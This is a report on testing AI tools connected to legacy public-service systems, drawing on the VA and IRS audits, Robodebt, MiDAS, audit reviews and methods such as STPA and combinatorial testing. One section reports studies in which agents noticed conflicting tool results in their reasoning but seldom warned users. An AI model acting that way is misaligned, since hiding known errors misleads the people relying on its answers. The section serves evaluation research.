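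These duties have had little time to produce results. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the group that includes benefit systems. The Act's original timetable also gave public authorities until August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use, unless a system's design changed significantly before then. Replacing an old database connected to an AI tool would not clearly count as a change to the tool's design, although connections often fail during such replacements.

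M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies have to test before deployment, assess the impact, monitor performance, train staff, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days to document that they were following these practices, so the deadline fell in April 2026.

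Appeals and consultation could reveal connection failures that a test of the model would not, because the people affected see the final result. In Michigan, appeals gave warning of a problem before the state reviewed its fraud findings. But people can appeal only after the harm, and only if they know that something went wrong.

A table in the British framework shows the project phases in which teams should examine each quality attribute. Transparency appears in five of the seven phases, which run from planning to monitoring, and compatibility in only one. A connection that works at launch can stop working when either system changes, as the Israeli blood test did when laboratories adopted a new kit. Elsewhere the framework advises teams to retest a model after any change to its data or processing pipeline, so a careful team would probably repeat the compatibility tests too, but it is difficult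 to find out when someone else's system has changed.

### A tested tool and an untested one

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the safeguards that apply to an AI tool depend on whether VA rates it high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) compares tools that clinicians used for similar work. Ambient AI Scribe, which VA is piloting, listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note. VA rated it high-impact, so the minimum practices applied, including testing before deployment. VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat are general-purpose chat tools in which VA staff can enter patient information and ask for a draft. VA did not rate them high-impact, so the minimum practices did not apply.

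To see how staff used the chat tools, the inspectors looked at an internal application for sharing prompts, the instructions that users give to a model. It held 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. The collection is small and comes only from people who chose to share their prompts, and VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical tasks. The prompts do show that some clinicians were using an untested tool for the job that VA had tested another tool to do.

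VA's leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and put the responsibility on the user. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas these tools write new text that may go into a patient's record. M-25-21 gave the leaders some support, since it directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". A clinician who checks every draft against their own memory of the visit can catch many errors but cannot see whether the same error keeps appearing in other people's notes.

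The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a rate of 1.5% for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The researchers classed 44% of these as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were major. Those rates depend on the prompt, and VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts its staff shared. The rates also describe only the AI-written text, so it would take a further test to find out how many errors remain in the record after a clinician's review.

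VA could not look for such errors afterwards either, because its records do not mark which notes a chat tool helped to write. The inspectors searched its patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The system had no category for AI, and the safety centre's AI lead said staff might file such a case under its outcome for the patient, so the search may have missed incidents. The hospital in Spokane had similarly received no warning of its undelivered orders.

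The health service agreed to the inspectors' second and third recommendations and agreed in principle to the first. It plans to write guidance by April 2027 requiring performance assessments before staff use general chat tools for clinical work, and monitoring afterward. It also plans to add AI to the list of causes in its safety reports. The inspectors did not publish the scribe's test results, so it is unclear whether VA tested only the wording of the scribe's notes or also what happened to them in the record system.

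### Missing test records at the US tax service

A high-impact rating does not ensure that anyone can check a tool's tests later. In September 2026, the inspector general for the IRS reported on how the agency evaluates its AI. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a review of five cases. One had documents setting out the test procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

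IRS managers told the inspectors that they had done the data checks and considered whether the data suited each use, but had not made it a priority to write down or standardise the procedures. Their account may be accurate, and five cases are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole agency. But without a record, nobody can tell whether a check covered the meaning of a field or only whether it was blank. Nor can anyone repeat the check after a neighbouring system changes. The agency accepted the recommendation to standardise these checks and said it had already acted on it.

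The impact assessments were also late. For the high-impact AI it was already using, the IRS told its inspectors that it would complete them by November 2026, about seven months after the government's deadline for documenting compliance. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some AI it was using. The IRS does have a written AI policy, which includes the special requirements from the Treasury's plan for complying with M-25-21.

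The minimum practices may apply to few of the IRS's tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025 and kept 65 of them off the public list because they were too sensitive or were research projects. At least 16 of the published uses involve the agency's own IT work, and the Treasury rated one of those as high-impact, FedScoop reported. A low rating may be right for a tool that helps programmers. But GAO also found that several bodies oversaw individual uses and none managed AI investments across the agency. Nobody was therefore well placed to notice if two low-rated tools fed data into the same legacy system.

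Monitoring during use also has weaknesses. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the inspector general could not tell whether the agency's chatbots worked well because the IRS's performance data were unreliable. Better evidence exists for the models that choose which tax returns to examine. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration pointed out in 2025 that the IRS could use the results of its examinations to evaluate those models. An examination follows the case to its outcome, so it could reveal a misread figure as well as a poor prediction. It would not reveal returns that the model wrongly passed over unless the IRS also examined some that the model did not select.

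### What published audits of AI look at

The wider research literature has a similar gap. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched for audits of AI that dealt with system integration, meaning how components, systems and the people responsible for them work together. They started with 4,259 documents, removed 1,468 duplicates and retracted papers, and kept 58 after screening the rest.

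Of the 58 documents, 40 set out to assess technical performance, more than any other quality. Most of the performance measures concerned the model. Only three of the qualities they covered were specific to integration.

| Quality | Meaning | Documents (of 58) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The mechanisms that link components and systems work together | 6 | 10.3% |
| Completeness | Each part of a process has everything it needs to function | 5 | 8.6% |
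| Oversight | Someone has clear authority over decisions wherever systems meet | 4 | 6.9% |

At most 15 of the 58 documents, or about a quarter, therefore assessed any of the three. Davis and colleagues selected these documents because they dealt with integration, so the shares for AI audits in general are presumably lower. However, an audit that lists "robustness" among its aims may test some connections without using the word "compatibility".

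A compatibility check may be shallow. One of the audits confirmed that legacy systems remained operational for data transfer, but the tax office's systems were also operational throughout Robodebt, and the transfers worked. A completeness check is better suited to the payslip example. Davis and colleagues illustrate it with a heart disease model that uses a patient's country of origin, where the data should be able to represent every relevant country. For a benefit system, the equivalent check is whether the pay field can represent every pay period.

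Of the documents reviewed, 65.5% proposed or outlined a method without applying an existing one, and only three dealt with public services. The search ended in November 2024, before M-25-21 and most of the work on AI agents. Davis and colleagues also left out formal technical standards, and they acknowledge that searching academic databases may under-represent work by companies and community groups. A government team that tests its interfaces every week probably wouldn't publish a paper about it, so the review is better evidence about research than about everyday testing.

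In a separate 2025 count, which the review cites, Rismani and colleagues found that 57.3% of the measures researchers have proposed for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Part of the difference may arise because researchers can get a model and a public dataset more easily than access to a working benefits office. The count does not cover how often anyone uses these measures.

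Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where dedicated audits of system integration date from the 1960s. They identify three conditions that those audits meet: independent auditors carry them out, follow a recognised standard, and test the whole system for system-level faults. The AI audits in the review met the last condition, because Davis and colleagues had selected them for it, but mostly failed the other two. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

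Aerospace also shows the limits of such a regime. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to integration failures, including a change to the control software that went into service without adequate review. The industry had the right kind of audit but did not apply it thoroughly enough to a late change. They regard such accidents as rare in aviation. The comparison with AI is loose, because aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, while each department has a different collection of old systems.

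### Who can test a whole service

An end-to-end test needs realistic cases, a way to pass them through every connected system, and the result for each person, but not access to the model's inner workings. Someone who enters a four-weekly payslip can see that the resulting award is too high without knowing how the payslip reader works. M-25-21 allows an agency that lacks a vendor's source code, model or data to send queries to the AI service and study the answers, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results. Both methods cover only the AI's output, so the agency has to continue the test through its own systems.

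Three parties usually each hold part of the relevant knowledge. The *provider*, which makes the AI system, can examine the model but normally never sees the claimants' records or awards. The integrator knows the links it built but may not know what the old software assumes. The *deployer*, the public body that uses the tool, has the live cases, the staff and the outcomes, so it is the only one that can normally follow a claim to its end, but it often has the fewest engineers. The National Audit Office notes persistent shortages of specialist skills in government and an imbalance of knowledge between departments and large technology suppliers.

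Deployers can also have an incomplete view of their own service. HMRC relied on the Home Office to match its travel data, and NATS relied on a manufacturer that understood the faulty connection better than NATS engineers did. Testing either service from end to end would have required a second organisation to cooperate.

Outside auditors face more obstacles. Only 25.9% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed describe any direct involvement by external vendors, and nearly three-quarters rely on internal auditing. A team that audited the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because it could not get access to the others. An audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca found that the company's dependence on outside partners for data and models limited what both the company and its auditors could examine. Access also affects who runs an audit. Developers and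 managers already have the logins, which makes an audit feasible but means they are checking their own work.

Davis and colleagues argue that the AI industry's concerns about intellectual property should not prevent auditors from getting access to its systems, since other industries share them. A shared inspection programme for medical devices gives regulators in several countries full access to the systems they audit, and ordinary IT auditors routinely see operational records. The argument is strong for trade secrets but weaker for personal data and security, which matter more in government. Britain's technology department would not let MPs publish a list of legacy systems, and an outsider with enough access to test a pension service end to end could also learn how to attack it. Accredited auditors working inside the department would reduce that risk.

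The AI Act requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt. The rule covers parts that go into the AI system. An old case system that only receives the output is not obviously such a part, so its supplier may have no duty to explain the assumptions about pay built into it.

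A department that has an AI tool developed and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, and takes on both sets of duties. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider. Davis and colleagues cite legal research that finds this threshold unclear for integrators who build on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). An integrator that adds the department's own instructions and a link to its records may not know whether it has become the provider. Critics quoted in the review also object that the Act concentrates on general-purpose models and covers the systems built on them much less. But a model's developer cannot test every service that uses it, so someone further down the chain would have to do most of that testing under any law.

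A provider can also change or withdraw a model that a service depends on. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. A changed model is harder to notice than a withdrawn one because it still returns answers. If the provider doesn't announce the change, the deployer has no reason to repeat its tests.

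When a department buys an AI tool, it can negotiate for advance notice, logs and a test version. To get the same from the supplier of the old system, it may have to reopen a contract decades older than the tool, with a company that knows the department has no alternative supplier.

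## Would component tests have caught the recorded failures?

A department that can get test access from one supplier but not another has to decide which tests to press for. The recorded failures offer some guidance, since investigators have identified the fault in each one and the department can ask which kind of test would have revealed it. Two of the eight cases below involved AI: the false diagnosis in a London patient's record and the hospital risk models, which researchers tested on past data.

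An interface check compares what one system sends with what the next one is built to receive. Monitoring after launch tracks inputs, complaints and outcomes.

| Case | Component test | Check at the interface | End-to-end test on real cases | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No. The arithmetic was correct | Yes. An annual total does not show fortnightly pay | Yes, if testers compared the debts with payslips | Yes, after the harm. People disputed their debts |
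| Michigan's MiDAS | No. Spreading wages over a quarter was part of the design | Yes. Quarterly wages have no weekly dates, and MiDAS could not read scanned forms | Yes. A small sample would have been enough | Yes, after the harm. Judges upheld few findings |
| VA's unknown queue | No. The queue kept undeliverable orders, as designed | Yes. The menu offered locations that had no link | Only if a test order used one of those locations | Yes, within days, from a count of orders sent and received |
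| Phoenix | Partly. Some functions had failed their tests, but those tests did not cover late entries | Partly. Departments reported mismatched data | Probably. The cancelled pilot would have paid real people | Yes, but too late to return to the old system |
| HealthCare.gov | Partly. It could expose slow database code, but not a login system planned for too few users | Partly. The teams would have had to agree whether browsing needed an account | Yes, with a realistic number of users | Yes, within two hours, in public |
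| NATS, 2023 | Yes, if it covered the written rule on duplicate waypoints | Partly. It could have exposed the resending loop | Unlikely. The combination was too rare | No. About 15 million flight plans had gone through |
| False diagnosis in London | Partly. It would measure wrong summaries, but not how many staff file | Yes. The hospital's address was in "Health City" | Only with many cases and reviewers working as usual | Yes, from comparing filed summaries with the original letters |
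| Hospital risk models | No. Scores on mixed old records looked good | Yes. Heart rates stopped arriving under the old code | Yes, but only with records from the new system | Yes. Staff could count missing inputs at once |

A component test would most clearly have caught the air traffic failure, because a tester could have checked the written design with an invented route. In Robodebt and MiDAS the design was wrong, so a test against the design would have passed despite the mistake.

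The interface column looks strong partly because of hindsight. It is easy to specify a check for heart rates under item 211 after learning that the code changed. Asking the right question also helps only if the answer is correct, and in Robodebt it was not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an Australian investigation of six people involved in the scheme, reproduces an exchange from January 2017. A newspaper article had just explained the averaging flaw, and the responsible minister asked over what period the department matched people's income. An adviser replied that the tax office provided data for every fortnight "to provide an annual figure", but the scheme relied on each employer's total for the year. A written interface contract approved by the tax office would have been less likely to be wrong than an email sent early on a Saturday.

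An end-to-end test depends on knowing the right outcome from another source. Robodebt began with a pilot on real people, but a pilot reveals a false debt only if someone finds out what the person earned each fortnight. Otherwise, a false debt looks correct when the person pays it without arguing.

### Twenty fraud findings

Michigan could have discovered that most of its computer's fraud findings were wrong by checking a small sample. The state eventually reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made without human involvement and that nobody had appealed. A random sample of 20 such findings would have contained 17 bad ones on average, and the chance that it contained 10 or fewer is about one in 4,000. The computer made roughly 1,800 of these findings a month, so if the state had checked 20 in the first month, it could have stopped before making most of the rest.

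The reviewers would have needed weekly wage data or the claimant's own evidence. Employers often failed to supply weekly wages, so the reviewers might have marked many sampled cases "cannot tell". That result would still have been a reason to stop, because a fraud finding needs proof.

The agency also had warnings from live cases. In July 2014 a judge dismissed one accusation because of MiDAS's "inability to read fact-finding information", according to the investigation that Government Technology republished. MiDAS went on making findings without staff until August 2015. If it made them at an even pace, it would have issued over 20,000 more in that time. A lawyer for the claimants argued that the warnings were already clear in April 2014. But each judge saw one case at a time, so somebody at the agency would have had to count the rulings to see how often MiDAS was wrong.

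### Faults that people already knew about

Tests can't help much if the people in charge already know about the fault and launch anyway. In at least three of the eight cases (Robodebt, Phoenix and HealthCare.gov), officials were warned about the fault or the missing tests before launch.

Robodebt has the longest paper trail. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that income averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The royal commission found that a document sent to the minister in February 2015 noted that averaging was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income and would require a change in the law. A month later, the proposal that went to the Cabinet's budget committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who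 objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". A director shared these reservations but felt under time pressure to continue.

Another chance came in January 2017, when the scheme was attracting heavy criticism. Karen Harfield, who ran the compliance work, told the royal commission that she had suggested declaring a major incident so that the department could check whether its original assumptions were still valid. By her account, her superior angrily dismissed the idea. The department instead defended averaging by saying it had been used since at least 1981. That history did not show that the calculation was right, and the earlier process had involved more human checking.

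Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme either. A reviewer who relies on a department's account of its own system can approve a system that the department has good reason to doubt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in a different department as they prepared the 2015 budget proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Averaging continued until late 2019, about five years after the first legal advice.

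The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals to the Cabinet include any legal advice on whether the law has to change. It also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind a compliance scheme and open its business rules to independent experts. The government, it said, should consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects. These measures would make known faults harder to leave out and would alert more people to faults, but someone would still need the authority to stop the launch.

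Test results don't always persuade managers to delay a launch. Phoenix's managers had records of failed tests and launched anyway, although a sample showing that most Robodebt debts were wrong might have been harder to dismiss than an official's doubts. A rule that any failed test blocks a launch would stop nearly all large projects, because they all go live with some known defects. A department can instead decide before testing which failures must block the launch, when nobody yet knows whether the rule will be inconvenient.

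### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against judging a model in isolation. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself can be ordinary, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore be to make it refuse to write emails in general. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model.

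The payslip reader is in a similar position. It reads £1,600 correctly but has no information that the case system lacks a code for four-weekly pay. The analogy is limited because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about deliberate misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also excluded overreliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where they agreed that studying the model makes sense.

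A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of the points it responds to but objects to a blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding where each belongs takes skill and care. The cases support this more modest view. Six had no AI model to improve, but the false diagnosis in London began with a bad summary, so a better model could have prevented it.

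*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on the general behaviour of large models with traditional safety engineering, which would, for example, assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

For a public service, the context includes the staff. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI projects in a large public school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, to identify children who may need help. The team collected its first data and began building the model within two months, but getting approval and access at more schools took over six months longer. The tool was also of little use without qualified staff to whom schools could refer the children it identified. The other project, which looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children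 reading, faced questions about who could see the risk scores and how to avoid stigmatising pupils. Testing either model's accuracy would not have raised these issues. Legara and colleagues propose a five-part checklist to supplement model testing, but two projects are thin evidence for it.

### Adding up the results for each part

A defender of component testing can reasonably say that testing everything together is impossible. If a claim passes through five systems, each with ten relevant conditions, testing every combination would take 100,000 cases. Testing each system separately in each condition takes 50, plus a check at each of the four connections. If every system delivers what the next one assumes, the separate results combine into a result for the whole chain, by the assume-guarantee reasoning that engineers use for hardware.

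Error rates can also be combined. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of cases that each part gets wrong, then

share of cases with any error ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅.

Five parts that each fail in 1% of cases can spoil at most 5% of cases, even if the errors are related. This limit holds only if the sum includes the failure rates of the connections between parts and testers measure each rate on the inputs the part will actually receive. In the payslip example, adding the reader's 1% failure rate to the case system's 0% gives 1%, but the true rate is about 9% because the connection fails for the 8% of claimants on four-weekly pay.

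Robodebt, MiDAS and the hospital models all broke an assumption that somebody could have written down and compared with the data. The method is weaker where the assumption is about what people will do. Phoenix depended on departments entering pay changes on time, and the unknown queue depended on somebody reading it. MiDAS assumed that claimants would see a questionnaire in an online account, and the London practice assumed that a reviewer would save the corrected version. Nobody can guarantee such behaviour the way a software supplier can guarantee a file format, so a department can only measure how often people do what is assumed and include that rate in the calculation.

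### Whether stronger models will notice bad data

Better models might make many of these tests unnecessary, because they could flag odd figures as a good clerk does, and they are trained on far more text about pay and benefits than any clerk has read. A capable model asked to calculate Robodebt debts would probably have flagged that an annual total does not show fortnightly earnings, a problem that a newspaper columnist pointed out in 2017.

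*Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle mistakes in a request, treats detecting an error, identifying it, correcting it and advising the user as separate tasks. This is useful because a model can detect an error without doing the rest.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. When the researchers changed a tool's answer to a plausible false one, models repeated it in 68.0% of searches, 40.1% of summaries and 35.5% of calculations. Even on questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool, a false search result replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases.

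The models were much better at rejecting absurd answers. When the search results gave one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models repeated it in 12.6% of cases. But the errors that did damage in government systems were plausible, such as a steady fortnightly wage or a familiar place name.

Larger models generally repeated fewer false answers, though not with every tool. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated about half of the plausible false search results. That test did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which may do better.

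The models did not always warn the user when they noticed a problem. When two of the models repeated a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of runs, and often contained the correct value. Across searches and calculations, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false result warned the user. Six models accepted 40.2% of false calculations from the tool but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same figures, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. A test in which someone types a wrong figure into a chat window could therefore make a model seem much better at catching errors than it will be when the figure comes from a database.

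Agents did even worse with long documents. When a second model had read a document and made a false claim about it, agents repeated the claim in 94.7% of cases. A family doctor's software that summarises an AI-written hospital letter could repeat false claims in the same way.

Models also need access to correct data. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small data tables and altered the results of their queries, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The tables stayed correct, so an agent could find the mistake by checking them again. Success on 118 tasks still fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent. Swapping two labels was hard to detect because the amounts remained reasonable.

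Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than a smaller OpenAI model in the same experiments, which supports the case for stronger models. On the numerical tasks, it succeeded in 68% to 85% of altered runs, compared with 32% to 62% for the smaller model. Running the task a second time also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%, because only the first result was false and the second attempt could find clean data.

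A further test examined whether agents' errors came from their judgement or from the data they could reach. Agents gave the right answer in all 48 retries when clean data was available on the second attempt, and in none of 48 when all the relevant data remained false. The test had only 24 tasks on three public tables, and the researchers set the agents' first query and introduced the errors on purpose, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a working benefits office. The result is still relevant to old systems, where every screen and report may draw on the same wrong field, so an agent that checks a claimant's pay three times could get the same wrong figure each time.

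Making a model more likely to question its input also has a drawback, because tools that extract or write up records are supposed to keep to their input. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview kept to its input about equally well across three variants of the data, with average scores of 4.91 to 4.94. A department wants a payslip reader to do this, but such a reader can also pass on a wrong record unchanged.

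Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge. The models then repeated 67.6% of false results, down from 75.4%, but their accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. If one search result in 100 were false, the instruction would stop about eight false answers and lose about 330 correct ones over 10,000 searches. Telling the models to check any conflict with further searches would stop about five false answers and leave accuracy with correct results unchanged.

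## Which tests find connection failures, and what do they cost?

A programme connecting an AI tool to an old system can use nine established methods to look for connection failures. The table lists them in order of use, from early planning to live service.

| Method | Finds | Tends to miss | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | Connections nobody had listed | What the data mean | Logs, old code and long-serving staff |
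| Hazard analysis (STPA) | Unsafe actions and missing feedback | Coding mistakes | Time from people who know the whole process |
| Interface contract | Data that break a written assumption | Assumptions nobody wrote down | Agreement between both systems' owners |
| End-to-end test | Wrong outcomes in the cases tested | Rare cases | Realistic data, test copies and correct answers |
| Shadow mode | Differences between past and live data | Effects on staff and claimants | A live data feed |
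| Parallel run | Differences from the old system | Mistakes that both systems make | Two working systems |
| Staged release | Problems with real users | Faults that appear only at full scale | A way back to the old system |
| Reconciliation | Missing and duplicate records | Records that arrive but mean something else | Counts from both sides |
| Incident reporting | Problems nobody foresaw | Harm nobody notices | Someone to read and count the reports |

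### Mapping the connections

A dependency map lists each connection that a case passes through, what data cross it and how often, who owns each side, and what happens to records that the receiving system rejects. If VA's staff had asked Cerner what happened to rejected orders, they could have learned of the unknown queue before the Spokane hospital switched systems.

Mapping every connection in an organisation may be impractical. NATS's 270 or so systems could form about 36,000 pairs (270 × 269 / 2), although most presumably exchange nothing. A programme can instead follow one kind of case, such as a claim from someone on four-weekly pay, and list only the connections it uses. This misses other teams that use the same data unnoticed. File-transfer logs can reveal some of these teams, but a job that runs once a year may not appear unless the logs cover a full year.

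Davis and colleagues divide the connections in AI audits into links between components, between a system and its environment, and between separate systems. Links with the environment are easy to leave off a technical map because they include people, such as a clerk who retypes a figure.

Most of the evidence for mapping comes from problems that arose without it. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners who turn experimental machine learning models into working systems. One recalled that a change to a database query feeding a model could have caused damage "close to millions of euros". Reducing contact between teams had saved time but allowed errors that did not stop the software from running. This is one person's recollection, but with a map that listed the query's users, whoever changed it would have known whom to ask.

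### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, Leveson's accident model. Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a claimant's bank details reaching a stranger. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they get. For each command, they ask four questions about how it could cause harm. The table applies these questions to an invented AI agent that can change a claimant's address.

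| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What if the command is missing? | A letter reports both hardship and a new address, and the agent deals only with the hardship |
| What if the agent gives it when it should not? | The letter mentions a daughter's address, and the agent saves it as the claimant's |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The agent changes the address after the overnight batch has printed the letters |
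| What if its effect ends too soon or lasts too long? | A temporary hospital address stays on the record after the claimant goes home |

Finally, the analysts work out what could lead to each of these situations and write requirements to prevent it. For the daughter's address, the agent might have to wait until the claimant confirms the change through a phone number already on the record.

STPA can reveal a problem before anyone builds the system. Analysts using it at the Spokane hospital would have asked what feedback a doctor gets after ordering a scan. They could then have noticed the misleading success message, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

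STPA gives no error rates, and it would not find a coding mistake like the logic missing from NATS's software. Its results also depend on who takes part. A control structure drawn only by managers will probably leave out the clerk who converts four-weekly pay, so the department has to release clerks from their normal work. The published evidence is mostly case studies, including comparisons with older methods like the one at the fertiliser plant, and many are by people who developed or teach STPA. These studies can show that STPA finds hazards other teams missed, but not how many accidents it prevents.

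### Interface contracts

A contract for the payslip reader's output might state that the amount is gross pay in pounds, that the period is weekly, two-weekly, four-weekly or monthly, and that a blank means no payslip arrived. Software can then check every record and hold any that breaks these rules. The old case system had no code for four-weekly pay, so its owners could not have accepted this contract and would have found the mismatch before running a test.

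A contract can also describe a whole batch. If 8% of claimants are on four-weekly pay, the chance that 100 unrelated claims include none of them is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

An alarm after 100 such claims would therefore rarely be false, unless the claims all came from one employer. This check can catch an error that looks normal in any single record.

*Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) applied contracts to programs that train random forests. Its software checked the code before training for steps that broke the machine learning library's assumptions. A large portion of the programs contained faults that raised no error. The programs came from Kaggle, a site where people share data analysis, so the rate may differ in software that government teams have reviewed.

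Researchers studying deaths in intensive care found similar faults in their own work. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day* lists several, including two laboratory measurements linked to the wrong codes and software that filled in missing values one way during training and another way during prediction. The software mismatch alone accounted for a 0.13 difference in AUROC. The analysis ran without errors each time, and the researchers found the faults only by checking its output files.

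A contract between two systems can't include assumptions that its writers don't know they are making. Both systems' owners must also agree to it, and the old system's supplier may charge for its time or may no longer have anyone who can answer the questions.

### How many combinations to test

Once a contract lists the possible values of each field, testers can work out how many combinations exist. Ten fields with five values each allow

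5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations.

Testing every combination of values in ten fields, each with five possible values, would take 113 days at one test a second. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests, because each test covers one pair for each of the 45 ways to choose two fields. Any two fields have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, and one test can cover only one of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. The minimum for ten fields is higher, because 25 tests can cover all pairs for at most six fields of this size.

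Testing pairs of conditions is a sensible starting point because most software failures need only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure required more than six conditions at once. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) later reported that testing pairs can reveal 50% to 97% of faults, depending on the study.

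In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, tests covering pairs of values detected over 80% of two kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, though it notes that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

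With v values per field and combinations of t fields, the minimum is at least vᵗ tests:

| Combinations covered | Minimum for five values per field |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 25 |
| Every group of four | 625 |
| Every group of six | 15,625 |

Kuhn and colleagues estimated that real test sets may be two to three times as large as this simple minimum. Software can generate the tests, but someone still has to know the correct result for each one.

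The 2023 flight plan failure needed six conditions, the top of the range that Kuhn and colleagues found. If each condition were a yes-or-no property of a flight plan, 2⁶ = 64 tests would cover every combination, including the one that NATS's 400,000 test plans missed. But testers would have had to choose those six properties without knowing about the failure.

The approach has other limits. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and these may overrepresent simple flaws, which may be easier to describe. Kuhn and colleagues warned that the method may work less well where failures depend on the order of events. Many connection failures do, such as when a pay change arrives after payday. A list of test values helps only if it includes the one that triggers the failure, such as four-weekly pay.

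### End-to-end tests and the rule of three

In an end-to-end test, staff enter a claim in a separate copy of the service that makes no payments, then compare the award with one an expert has calculated by hand. If all the results are correct, the 3/n limit for translated code also applies here.

Suppose a service gets a share p of cases wrong. The chance that n independent cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

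p ≈ 3/n.

If n test cases produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. With 3,000 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 430 people on a payroll of 430,000. To bring the bound down to one person on that payroll, testers would need about 1.3 million clean cases, three times the number of employees.

It takes about 92,000 random tests to have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. With 10,000 tests, the chance is only 63%. A guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) mistakenly states that about 10,000 prompts are enough for 99.99% confidence.

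Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare circumstances. If one claimant in 10,000 has an unusual type of pension, a random sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including one. Testers can pick such claimants deliberately, but they still need a random sample for the 3/n bound to apply to the whole population.

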